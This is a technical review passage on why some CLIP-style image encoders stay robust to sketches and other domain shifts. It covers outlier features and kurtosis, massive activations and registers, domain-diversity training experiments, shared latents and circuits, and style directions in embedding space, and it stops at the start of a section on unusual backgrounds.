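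## How do the representations of robust encoders differ from those of fragile ones?

Training data largely determine how robust a CLIP-style encoder is, so encoders trained on different data should also represent images differently. Crabbé and colleagues compared 39 encoders and found outlier features in most of the robust ones and none of the fragile ones. Outlier features are coordinates of the embedding with far larger values than the rest. This doesn't show that the large coordinates help an encoder recognise a sketch, and the study didn't test encoders with those coordinates switched off.

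### The 39 encoders

Crabbé and colleagues studied encoders with five architectures: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Sixteen are robust zero-shot CLIP models pretrained on web image collections such as OpenAI's, LAION and YFCC. Fine-tuning each of these on ImageNet gave 16 more. They added four ordinary classifiers trained only on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and three ResNet-50 CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, whose images are too uniform to make a model robust.

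| Encoder | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's CLIP, zero-shot | 68% | 60% | 31 points |
| The same encoder, fine-tuned | 81% | 55% | 15 points |
| ViT-B/16, ordinary classifier | 80% | 41% | 2 points |
| ResNet-50, CLIP on ImageNet-Captions | 28% | 10% | 0 points |

*Effective robustness here comes from the rounded accuracies and the trend line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted to ImageNet-trained classifiers.*

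The fine-tuned encoder keeps about half of its effective robustness, so it is neither clearly robust nor clearly fragile. Robustness here is also measured with ImageNet as the only reference test. Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge that adding a second reference test from the pretraining data removes the robustness advantage, as Shi and colleagues had shown.

The analysis focused on the final embedding. CKA similarity between each zero-shot encoder and its fine-tuned version often dropped sharply in the last layer.

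### Outlier features

To detect outlier features, Crabbé and colleagues computed the kurtosis of each embedding, a measure of how far its most extreme values lie from the rest. For an embedding $h$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\text{Kurtosis}(h) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of that one embedding. They then averaged the result over the ImageNet test images. Coordinates that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution give about 3, whatever their scale. Much higher values mean that a few coordinates stand far apart from the others.

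Suppose an embedding has 512 coordinates, of which 511 are about 1 in size, with positive and negative signs balanced, and one is 30. The mean is then about 0.06 and the standard deviation about 1.66, so the large coordinate lies 18 standard deviations from the mean. Kurtosis averages the fourth powers of these distances. The large coordinate's term is $18^4$, or about 105,000, and dividing by 512 gives a kurtosis of a little over 200. The other 511 coordinates together add about 0.1 to the kurtosis.

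Crabbé and colleagues describe outlier features as typically several orders of magnitude above the average activation. This comparison may exaggerate how extreme they are, because positive and negative coordinates cancel in an average. In the example, a value of 30 is about 500 times the average but only 30 times the size of a typical coordinate.

Robust zero-shot encoders had a kurtosis well above 3 in every architecture, including the ResNets. The four ordinary classifiers and the three ImageNet-Captions models all had a kurtosis near 3. Fine-tuning lowered the kurtosis enough that Crabbé and colleagues count the fine-tuned encoders as having no outlier features.

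The tests also covered two CoCa models, which learn to write captions as well as match them to images. After fine-tuning, kurtosis fell from 12.0 to 3.6 in the smaller model and from 15.5 to 4.6 in the larger one. For comparison, a vector with 511 Gaussian coordinates of standard deviation 1 and one coordinate of 9 would have a kurtosis of about 12.

A high kurtosis is therefore a sign of robustness, but an encoder with a low kurtosis can also be robust. Crabbé and colleagues say that "most", not all, of the robust zero-shot encoders have outlier features. The fine-tuned encoders have none, yet many still have considerable effective robustness. Someone choosing between downloaded encoders could compute the kurtosis without any shifted images, but shouldn't reject an encoder because its kurtosis is 3.

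### Directions that matter to the classifier

A large coordinate has no effect on the prediction if the classifier ignores it. To check this, Crabbé and colleagues took the classifier's weight matrix $W$, which turns an embedding into class scores, and applied a singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

This splits the classifier into separate channels. Channel $i$ measures how far the embedding points along the direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and spreads it over the classes in the proportions given by $u_i$. A direction matters if the classifier gives it a large singular value and if embeddings tend to point along it. The importance score multiplies the two, where $h^{(n)}$ is the embedding of image $n$ out of $N$:

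$$\text{Importance}(i) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\cos\left(v_i, h^{(n)}\right)\right|$$

In the same example, suppose that the directions $v_i$ are the coordinates. The embedding then has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the outlier's direction and about 0.03 with each of the others. If the outlier's singular value is five times as large as each of the others, its direction is 150 times as important as any other. Crabbé and colleagues call such a direction a privileged direction.

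All the robust zero-shot encoders had a privileged direction. The fine-tuned encoders usually had a weaker one, and the ordinary classifiers had none. Crabbé and colleagues nevertheless reject privileged directions as an indicator of robustness, saying that some non-robust models also have them. Their paper is inconsistent about this. In an appendix, they say that the ImageNet-Captions models have a few directions slightly above the bulk, but none that stand out by orders of magnitude as in the robust encoders. Either way, the fine-tuned encoders show that a privileged direction can remain after an encoder loses its outlier features and much of its robustness.

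The importance score also has a weakness for zero-shot classifiers. The text vectors that make up $W$ share a common component, so the direction with the largest singular value may raise every class's score by nearly the same amount. That direction would get a high importance score but barely affect which class is predicted.

Crabbé and colleagues tested how many directions the classifiers need by deleting directions in order of singular value, smallest first. The zero-shot encoders, the fine-tuned encoders and the ordinary classifiers all kept their accuracy and effective robustness with 80% of the directions gone, so relying on few directions is not what makes an encoder robust. When even more directions were deleted, the ordinary classifiers lost accuracy fastest.

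### Counting concepts

Crabbé and colleagues tested whether robust encoders represent more concepts than fragile ones. They used Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each direction $v_i$, they scored the images by how far their embeddings point along it and checked whether the images with a given concept scored highest.

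The study used average precision to measure how well a direction ranks images that show a concept above those that don't. If three images show the concept and they rank first, second and fourth, the shares of images showing it down to those ranks are 1, 1 and 0.75, which average 0.92. A direction counts as encoding a concept if its average precision is at least 0.9, so this one would just qualify.

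OpenAI's ViT-B/32 encoded 689 of the concepts in at least one direction before fine-tuning and 557 after. An ordinary classifier with the same architecture encoded 559. Most of the concepts in a fine-tuned encoder were already there before fine-tuning.

Crabbé and colleagues have withdrawn their claim that the number of concepts an encoder represents is a second signature of robustness. They made the claim in the 2023 version of their paper, where the zero-shot encoders were more robust than the others but had also finished their training on captions instead of class labels. For the 2024 version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they added the ImageNet-Captions models, which were trained on captions but were not robust. These models also encoded many concepts. They now suggest that captions, which mention much more than an object's class, enrich the representation.

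The ViT-B/32 figures support the withdrawal. The fine-tuned encoder and the ordinary classifier encode almost the same number of concepts, yet their effective robustness is about 8 points and 1 point. The average number of concepts per direction is no better as a guide, at least among the ResNet-50 CLIP models:

| Pretraining data | Effective robustness | Concepts per direction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 points | 3.0 |
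| CC-12M (captioned web images) | 14 points | 5.3 |
| YFCC | 7 points | 6.4 |
| ImageNet-Captions, titles only | 0 points | 10.5 |
| ImageNet-Captions, titles, descriptions and tags | 0 points | 4.5 |

The robust vision transformers encode between 11 and 16 concepts per direction. The ResNets show the opposite pattern, which is evidence against Crabbé and colleagues' earlier suspicion that robustness makes each direction mix more concepts.

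All these counts depend on the classifier's own directions. They exclude concepts that an encoder represents clearly along some other direction, or only through a combination of several directions. Fine-tuning changes $W$, and therefore the classifier's directions, so a lower count doesn't prove that the encoder has lost the information.

### Textures in the privileged directions

Crabbé and colleagues also examined which concepts the most privileged direction encodes. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16 the top three were "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated", and in its ResNet-50 the top one was "knitted". After fine-tuning, more specific concepts replaced them: a martial arts gym in the ViT-B/16, a tennis court in the ViT-B/32, a mountain pass in the ResNet-50 and a flight of stairs in the ResNet-101.

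The pattern is less consistent than these examples suggest. The paper lists concepts for 13 zero-shot encoders. The top concept is a texture for seven of them and a scene or building, such as an ice cream parlour, a jail cell or a temple, for the other six.

Texture is also unlikely to explain success on drawings, since most drawings have little of it. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP models lean towards shape when they make predictions, and that fine-tuning on ImageNet weakens this tendency. This is compatible with a direction that separates meshed images from smooth ones, because such a direction need not determine whether the model predicts a lion or a teapot.

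### Is the link causal?

The claim that only robust encoders have outlier features is based on a comparison with seven fragile ones. Four are ordinary classifiers, which differ from CLIP in their training objective as well as their data. The other three share CLIP's objective, but all are ResNet-50s trained on the same images with different amounts of text. ViT-L/14 has no fragile counterpart because Crabbé and colleagues could not get one to train properly on ImageNet alone.

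They provide some further evidence by blending the weights of each zero-shot encoder with those of its fine-tuned version. As the share of fine-tuned weights grew, kurtosis and effective robustness tended to fall together. But the number of concepts, which they had rejected as an indicator, also tended to fall. Many properties that differ between the zero-shot and fine-tuned encoders will change steadily as the weights are blended, whether or not those properties are related to robustness.

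The main comparison also uses ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it shows how encoders differ from one another but not how one encoder's representations change between photographs and sketches. Crabbé and colleagues computed kurtosis on the shifted test sets for the blended encoders, but kurtosis doesn't depend on which coordinate is large. Suppose a photograph's embedding and a sketch's embedding both have a kurtosis of about 200, but the outlier is in coordinate 3 for the photograph and coordinate 7 for the sketch. Their cosine similarity would be only about 0.4, even if all the other coordinates agreed.

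Crabbé and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining on large and varied data causes both outlier features and robustness. They do not argue that the outlier features make an encoder robust. If their hypothesis is right, the outliers could be a by-product, and removing them might not affect robustness.

### Massive activations

Researchers have found similar features, called massive activations, in other networks and have tried removing them. A massive activation is a coordinate of an intermediate activation that is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In large language models, massive activations typically appear in early layers and fade shortly before the output. But Crabbé's outlier features are in the final embedding, so the two may not be the same phenomenon.

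*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports massive activations in a small network trained on handwritten digits, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, and small vision transformers. Large and varied training data therefore don't seem necessary to produce them. This counts against the common-cause hypothesis, but only to the extent that massive activations and outlier features have the same origin.

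Fahradyan and colleagues propose that massive activations protect a network against adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to the input designed to cause a mistake. A ReLU neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches on or off where $w^{\top}x + b = 0$, and the distance of an activation $x$ from that boundary is

$$\frac{|w^{\top}x + b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

For a neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) and no bias, the activation (0.1, 0.1) is only 0.14 from the boundary, so a nudge of 0.2 can flip the neuron. If the first coordinate is 30 instead, the distance is about 18 and the same nudge cannot flip it. The argument holds only if the neuron puts enough weight on the large coordinate, and the proof does not cover attention or normalisation layers.

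Setting the four largest activations to zero in a very small vision transformer reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 39.8% to 21.9%, while zeroing four random activations left it at 38.8%. Zeroing the largest four also reduced ordinary accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so part of the effect may be due to general damage to the network.

The effect of removing a massive activation depends on the method. Fahradyan and colleagues recount earlier experiments in which zeroing massive activations badly degraded performance, while replacing them with their average value changed almost nothing. A network may need these activations to hold a large constant value without using them to carry information about the input.

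There is a little evidence from CLIP. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that adversarial attacks on OpenCLIP push its massive activations to much lower values. But these attacks change an image far less than a shift from photograph to drawing does, so an encoder could resist every small perturbation of a lion photograph and still fail on a charcoal drawing of a lion.

### Outlier tokens and registers

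Vision transformers also have outlier tokens, patch tokens whose whole vector is unusually long. They tend to appear in plain background areas, but shifting the image slightly can change which patches they occupy. When Ro and colleagues shifted the crop of an image by one patch, the class token's attention to outlier tokens in ViT-B/16 moved by 5.4 patches on average, compared with 2.5 for its attention to other patches.

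Outlier tokens do not distinguish robust encoders from fragile ones. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports them in both small and large encoders, and in DeiT3, a family of transformers trained on ImageNet labels. A base-size OpenCLIP encoder had at least as many as a much larger one.

The usual remedy is a register, an extra token that belongs to no patch, where the network can put these large values instead. Registers normally have to be included from the start of training, but Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add one afterwards. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer seemed to drive the formation of the outlier tokens. By editing such neurons, they moved the large values out of the image and into an added token, and zero-shot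 accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. When they set the neurons to zero instead, accuracy dropped by about 20%. The encoder evidently needs the large values, but they don't have to be in any particular patch.

They also moved the outliers onto image patches that contained misleading written words, which cut the success rate of attacks using such words on OpenAI's CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%. This works because an outlier token loses the content of its own patch, so the edit hides the word. We can infer little about drawings from this result, because they have no misleading words to hide.

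Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation*, did measure accuracy under domain shift, using DINOv2 encoders trained with and without registers. They trained a linear classifier on ImageNet for each encoder, using the class token and the average of the patch tokens:

| DINOv2 encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
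|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant, no registers | 86.5% | 73.4% | 77.6% | 61.2% |
| Giant, registers | 87.1% | 75.4% | 79.1% | 62.9% |
| Base, no registers | 84.5% | 55.5% | 63.9% | 50.9% |
| Base, registers | 84.2% | 54.6% | 65.0% | 53.6% |

The giant encoder did not become less robust when registers cleared the outliers out of its patches, and its accuracy on all three shifted sets rose slightly. The registers may not explain this gain, because accuracy on sketches rose even more with the base-size DINOv2, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no high-norm tokens. Encoders with and without registers come from separate training runs, which could account for differences of this size.

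Registers also move the large values instead of removing them. When Yellapragada and colleagues gave the classifier the registers instead of the average patch token, the giant encoder's accuracy on sketches rose to 64.4%, so the registers hold information that is useful under shift. Outlier tokens are hard to remove completely. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that when the most extreme tokens in a vision transformer are masked, other tokens become extreme and take over their role.

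None of these experiments edits the large coordinates of a CLIP embedding and then measures accuracy on drawings. A test that would take little compute is to replace each outlier coordinate in a robust zero-shot encoder's embeddings with its average over ImageNet photographs, then compare the loss of accuracy on photographs and renditions of the same classes. Using the average instead of zero keeps any constant that the classifier depends on. If accuracy fell much more on renditions than on photographs, the outliers would contain information needed to classify drawings. If it fell on neither, they would look more like a by-product of the training that made the encoder robust.

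## Does the encoder represent a photograph and a drawing of the same object in the same way?

The encoder represents a photograph and a drawing of the same object in only partly the same way, and how much the two representations share depends on which pictures it was trained on. The best evidence comes from small CLIP models trained on data that researchers assembled domain by domain. Models trained on a wider mix of styles recognise most kinds of drawing better, and their embeddings of drawings and photographs have more latents in common. Quick doodles are the exception. A model can learn to recognise doodles of hundreds of other objects and still fail to recognise a doodled lion, even though it was trained on lions in every other style.

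### Four training sets and one test

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied two abilities of CLIP models. Domain generalisation is the ability to recognise objects in a domain that was absent from the training data. Compositional generalisation is the ability to recognise a class in a particular domain when the model has trained on the class and on the domain but not on the two together. For example, a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats would need it to recognise a sketched dog.

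OpenAI keeps its encoders' training images secret, so nobody can use those encoders to answer these questions. Kempf and colleagues therefore trained their own. They started with ImageNet-Captions and the photographs from DomainNet, then added different mixtures of DomainNet's other five domains. DomainNet has no captions, so they made captions by putting the class names into templates. Half the time the template used a general word, as in "an image of a lion", and half the time it named the domain, as in "a sketch of a lion".

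When sketches were the test domain, the "natural only" training set contained only the photographs. The "leave-out-domain" set added clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles of every class, but no sketches. The two compositional sets included sketches of 330 of DomainNet's 345 classes. The low-diversity set combined these sketches with photographs alone, and the high-diversity set combined them with photographs and the four other domains.

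The test was the same for every model: sketches of the remaining 15 classes, which include lion, banana, saxophone and traffic light. Photographs of these classes were in all the training sets. The model had to choose among all 345 class names, so guessing would score about 0.3%. Kempf and colleagues kept the training sets at similar sizes and repeated the procedure with each of the other domains as the test domain. These are the averages of three training runs with a ResNet-50 encoder:

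| Training set | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Leave-out-domain | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Compositional, low diversity | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| Compositional, high diversity | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| High diversity plus the tested classes | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

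Adding other domains to the training data raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, without any DomainNet sketches. Clip art and paintings contributed most of this gain, while infographics and doodles added little or slightly lowered accuracy. For clip art, adding sketches helped most. A new style therefore helps mainly when it resembles the test style. Accuracy on paintings did not improve, perhaps because paintings often have about as much detail as photographs, so training on photographs was already enough.

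Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures also improved, from 15.0% to 27.4% on sketches. Kempf and colleagues' appendix shows that the classifier beat CLIP on every domain except sketches in the leave-out-domain setting, although they describe CLIP as consistently better. CLIP's advantage was larger in the compositional settings, for example 28.1% against 22.2% on sketches with high diversity. Captions may help with partly familiar domains, but an encoder can learn to generalise to a new domain without them.

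### Why some sketches can be worse than none

Kempf and colleagues found that training on sketches of 330 classes gave a model little or no help in recognising sketches of 15 other classes. Accuracy was 28.1% with the added sketches and 30.1% without them. This drop is a less reliable finding than the lack of a clear benefit, because it is small and did not appear in every version of the experiment. When the starting data was CC12M, a larger set of captioned web images, the model trained on some sketches did slightly better than the one trained without them.

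Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model learns a shortcut, namely that every sketch shows one of the 330 sketched classes. The contrastive loss could plausibly cause this. No training sketch showed a lion, so whenever a batch contained a sketch and a caption about a lion, the two were mismatched and training pushed them apart. Sketches and captions about dogs sometimes matched. Pencil lines would therefore have become evidence against "lion" and for classes like "dog".

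A test of this idea replaced the DomainNet sketches with images from ImageNet-Sketch, using only classes that have no counterpart in DomainNet. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% in the high-diversity setting and from 19.2% to 27.1% in the low-diversity one. The mechanism predicts this increase. Training still pushes sketches away from captions about lions, but it now does the same for all 345 candidate classes, so none of the wrong answers has an advantage. The encoder also still trains on sketches.

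The swap also changed where the sketches came from, which could account for some of the gain. In a further experiment, Kempf and colleagues kept the ImageNet-Sketch images in the training set and gradually removed the DomainNet classes from its sketches. Accuracy mostly rose as they removed more classes, which supports the shortcut explanation. Ordinary classifiers had the same problem and improved from 22.2% to 30.1% after the swap.

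The encoder may therefore represent the lion in its embedding even if it scores low on sketched lions. The low score may occur because the text vector for another class, one with familiar sketches, scores slightly higher.

When training included sketches of the tested classes, accuracy reached 44.3%. Sketches of unrelated objects, together with the other domains, closed about 70% of the gap between the natural-only model's accuracy and this figure. But the figure depends on the training mixture. A low-diversity model trained on the tested classes reached 50.3%, probably because sketches made up more of its training set.

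When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed only LAION's closest matches to the test images, CLIP lost little accuracy on sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation also explains this result, though they add that other factors could have contributed.

### Counting shared latents

If training on more domains teaches an encoder to represent objects similarly across styles, a drawn lion and a photographed lion should share more latents. The PatchSAE hen pair was one such case. Kempf and colleagues measured the overlap across all 15 test classes.

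They fitted SAEs with 4,096 latents to the final embeddings. The training images included all of DomainNet, including its drawings. For each class, they listed the $k$ most important latents in each domain and calculated what percentage of these two domains shared.

Suppose $k$ is 5 and the top latents for photographed lions stand for a mane, a cat-like face, fur, grass and sunlight. The top latents for sketched lions stand for a mane, a cat-like face, fur, pencil lines and a white background. The two lists share three of their five latents, so the overlap is 60%.

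The leave-out-domain models had 7.1 percentage points more overlap than the natural-only models for clip art and 4.1 points more for sketches, averaged over $k$ = 5, 10, 15 and 20. For the high-diversity compositional models, the gains were 6.9 and 3.4 points. These differences are modest, since with lists of five latents, a gain of 7.1 points means one more shared latent in about every third comparison.

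The gains in overlap came with better accuracy. In the models used for this test, the leave-out-domain training set raised accuracy by 6.5 points on clip art and 2.9 on sketches. But accuracy did not always rise with overlap. The high-diversity compositional models were slightly more accurate than the leave-out-domain models, even though they had slightly less overlap.

Kempf and colleagues report only the increases, so we don't know whether drawings and photographs share most of their top latents or only a few. The count also includes any shared latent, whether it represents the lion or the background. They had to use the CC12M models because SAEs fitted to the ImageNet-Captions models gave poor latents. CC12M contains many sketches and clip art, so its "natural only" model had trained on drawings too, and the increase might be larger with cleaner data.

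### Why the doodles failed

DomainNet's "quickdraw" images are crude line doodles. The high-diversity model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes whose doodles it had seen in training, but only 1.7% of those from the 15 classes whose doodles were held out. The held-out doodles aren't especially hard to classify, since a model trained on doodles of those classes reached 51.5%. What the high-diversity model had learned about lions from photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches didn't carry over to doodles of lions.

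Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions were causing the model to separate doodles from the other domains. Half of the captions named the domain, so the model could lower its loss by grouping all doodles near the text vectors for "doodle" without matching each one closely to other pictures of the same object. A plot of the embeddings was consistent with this, showing the doodles in a separate cluster. They then trained a new model with only general captions, such as "an image of a lion". The doodles overlapped with the other domains in the new plot, but accuracy on the held-out classes fell to 0.7%, and accuracy on the other classes was 46.2%.

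So the wording of the captions largely determined whether the final embeddings separated doodles from other images. Caption wording probably matters for encoders trained on web images too, since web captions often describe a picture as a sketch or a painting.

The experiment also shows why plots of embeddings can mislead, since two domains can overlap completely without their objects matching. Suppose photographs of lions have the embedding (1, 0) and photographs of saxophones (0, 1), while doodled lions have (0, 1) and doodled saxophones (1, 0). The doodles and photographs occupy the same two points, so the domains would look perfectly aligned in a plot coloured by domain. But every doodled lion has the same embedding as the photographed saxophones. A useful test should check whether a doodled lion is closer to photographed lions than to photographs of other things.

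### Do drawings and photographs use the same neurons?

Kempf and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the failure. The model may process doodles through largely different neurons than it uses for other images, even if the final embeddings end up in the same region. Those neurons could work for the doodled classes in the training set but not for other classes. They tested for this separation in three ways, using the model trained with general captions.

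They first used CKA, which measures how similarly two sets of activations are arranged. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each class in each domain, then compared these averages between domains. Doodles were less similar to the other domains than those domains were to one another, and the gap was wider for the 15 held-out classes.

They then estimated how much each class score would change if they set a given neuron to zero, and listed the 10% of neurons in each layer with the largest effect. They compared the lists for two domains with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 100 neurons have 50 in common, the index is 50/150, or 0.33. Doodles shared the fewest of these neurons with the other domains.

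In the last test, they linked each important neuron to the three earlier neurons that affected it most, producing a graph of a circuit, a group of connected neurons that contributes to a particular prediction. They compared these graphs using a Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel. The kernel gives each neuron a new label that combines its own label with those of its neighbours, repeats this three times, and counts how many labels two graphs share. Two graphs therefore score highly only if they contain the same neurons with similar connections. Doodles had an average similarity of 0.218 to the other domains, while the average for the remaining domains was 0.268. Infographics were next lowest at 0.246 and were also the second-hardest domain for the models.

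Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires sufficiently shared features and circuits, but their evidence is a correlation. Doodles look very different from other pictures, so almost any network might process them differently, whether or not that difference causes the errors. The errors could also cause the low similarity. If the model doesn't recognise a doodled lion, the neurons that most affect its "lion" score may be fairly arbitrary, so we should not expect them to match the ones it uses for photographed lions.

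One detail does fit their explanation. The circuits for doodles were about equally unusual for classes the model had trained on as doodles (0.218) and for held-out classes (0.211), although accuracy was 46.2% on the trained classes and 0.7% on the held-out ones. A separate route that works only for trained classes would produce this pattern. But to show that sharing features affects accuracy, researchers would need to change how much is shared. For instance, they could train an encoder to use similar intermediate features for doodles and other pictures, then check whether accuracy on new doodled classes improves.

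These models are also much smaller than the encoders most people use, and their training sets had about half a million to ten million images, compared with OpenAI's 400 million. Kempf and colleagues found that domain diversity also helped with most of the other starting datasets, architectures and losses they tried, but the small vision transformer only improved from 5.9% to 8.2% on sketches. The circuits of a large, accurate transformer could differ considerably from those of these models.

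### Is an embedding the sum of an object and a style?

The simplest way for an encoder to handle new combinations would be to represent the object and the medium separately and add them. A sketched lion would then have the embedding

$$f_v(x) = u_{\text{lion}} + u_{\text{sketch}}$$

and a photographed lion would have the same first term with $u_{\text{photo}}$ as the second.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that an encoder must have this structure under idealised conditions. The proof covers concepts with two possible values each and linear classifiers trained on only some of the combinations. For the classifiers to work on every combination, and give the same predictions whichever valid training set they learned from, the embeddings must be sums of this kind, and the change in the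 embedding from one object to another must be at right angles to the change from one medium to another.

An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a photographed dog has the embedding (1, 0), a photographed lion has the embedding (3, 0), and a classifier trained on these photographs labels anything with a first number above 2 as a lion. If sketching adds (0, 2) to every embedding, the sketched lion is at (3, 2) and the classifier labels it correctly. If sketching adds (−1.5, 2) instead, every embedding still shifts by the same amount, but the sketched lion is at (1.5, 2) and the classifier labels it as a dog. If sketching shifts each animal differently, sketches of dogs can't be used to predict where sketched lions will be.

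In real encoders, an image's embedding is partly a sum of one vector per concept. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models on image collections with controlled combinations of concepts, including one of simple shapes that vary in position, size, colour and orientation. They kept only the part of each embedding that was relevant to the concepts and rescaled it so that a few strong directions wouldn't dominate. The sum explained about 40% to 60% of the remaining variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts were nearly at right angles to each other, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

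Encoders whose embeddings were closer to such sums were also more accurate on combinations that their classifiers hadn't trained on. This agrees with what Kempf and colleagues found about shared features. However, it is again a correlation, and a square that changes colour is a much simpler case than a lion that changes from a photograph to a sketch. Such sums also can't distinguish an image of a red cube and a blue ball from one of a blue cube and a red ball, because both images contain the same colours and shapes. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues report that the accuracy of CLIP models falls steadily as such pairings become less familiar.

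### Style directions

Researchers used directions in CLIP's embedding space to represent styles well before anyone tested how consistent those directions were. *StyleGAN-NADA* (2021) trained an image generator to shift its pictures along the direction from a text description of the old domain to a description of the new one. It could also compute the direction from three to five example images, which avoided some of the text's biases. *Parts of Speech-Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (2023) built a subspace, or group of directions, for "artistic style". Removing this subspace from embeddings erased the style from the pictures that a CLIP-based generator made from them. *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (2025) described the difference between clip art and photographs with words such as "cartoon", "draw" and "illustration".

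These methods work well enough to suggest that pictures in the same style have something in common, but they don't show that a style changes every embedding in the same way. *StyleComposer* (2026) tested this in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 by applying the same kinds of edit to different scenes and comparing the directions in which the embeddings moved. The average cosine similarity between scenes was 0.24 for changes of colour and 0.37 for changes of texture, where 1 would mean that the direction could be reused for any content.

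*StyleComposer* reasonably treats these values as closer to unrelated directions than to a reusable one. Still, they are far from zero for a 512-dimensional space, where two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. If each scene's movement combines a part common to all scenes with a part unrelated between scenes, a cosine of 0.24 means that the common part accounts for 24% of the squared distance, and for texture it would be 37%. So these edits do share a style direction, but most of the movement depends on the picture's content. The edits were applied to scenes in a photographic style, so a change from photograph to sketch could be either more or less consistent.

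*SHED* (2026) tries to remove the domain from an image's embedding by subtracting its domain's average embedding, on the expectation that mainly class information will be left. Subtraction removes the part of a style that is the same for every picture, but not the part that varies with the content. It can also remove class information. If most of the sketches in a collection show animals, their average embedding will partly represent animals.

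*SPACE* (2026) instead uses the text vectors for the class names to define a "semantic" subspace, and treats whatever lies outside it as domain information. With $P$ for the projection onto that subspace, an embedding $f$ splits into

$$f = Pf + (f - Pf)$$

The split is useful for training, but it can't fully separate style from content. If the subspace contains all the class vectors, then every class vector $w_k$ is orthogonal to $f - Pf$, and the zero-shot score is $w_k \cdot f = w_k \cdot Pf$. The part that *SPACE* assigns to the domain, $f - Pf$, therefore has no effect on which class scores highest. So when a change of style makes a zero-shot classifier call a lion a dog, the change must have altered $Pf$, the part of the embedding labelled as semantic.

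### Does CLIP favour content over style?

Studies of art seem to disagree about how much CLIP's embeddings reflect style. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) concludes that they reflect objects and scenes more than features such as brushwork and colour palette. In one example, a Post-Impressionist painting was slightly less similar to the text for its own style (0.167) than to the text for academic art (0.171). The paper's explanation is that captions usually describe what a painting shows rather than how the artist painted it.

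*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) found that paintings by people and by AI separate along the main directions in which the embeddings vary, although nobody had trained the encoder to tell them apart. Image statistics at several scales explained these directions best, and people mostly can't see the differences. Mayilvahanan and colleagues built domain classifiers on a CLIP encoder, and these also distinguished photographs from renditions well.

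Both results can be true, because an encoder may record how someone made a picture without organising that information by art-historical category. A caption is more likely to contain "sketch" than "Post-Impressionist". An encoder can also record style without storing it separately from content. *SCFlow* (2025), which trains a model to separate the two, found that they overlap heavily in CLIP's original embeddings.

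The evidence from DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, is mixed. *StyleDecoupler* (2026) assumes that DINO's features contain mainly content, and subtracts them from CLIP's to isolate style. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) partly supports this assumption, since DINOv2's features were much better at finding pictures with the same content than with the same style. But the CLIP latent for crashes that Stevens and colleagues found, which covered both photographs and cartoons, had no good DINOv2 counterpart, although one would expect an encoder that mainly represents content to match drawings with photographs well.

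That result comes from a single latent, while the retrieval scores cover whole collections, so there is broader evidence that DINOv2 encodes content. The two findings may also be compatible, because matching pictures of the same thing in different styles may only require recognising its shape, whereas a crashed plane and a cartoon of a car accident have different shapes.

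## What happens inside the encoder when a shift makes it fail?

When a misleading background makes a CLIP-style encoder misclassify an animal, the embedding often still contains enough information to recognise the animal. Researchers have corrected many such errors without retraining the encoder, by removing the contributions of a few attention heads. Written words in an image also influence the embedding through particular heads. The cause of failure is much less clear for cluttered or unusual scenes, where a 2026 audit found no consistent pattern across heads.

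### Animals on unusual backgrounds

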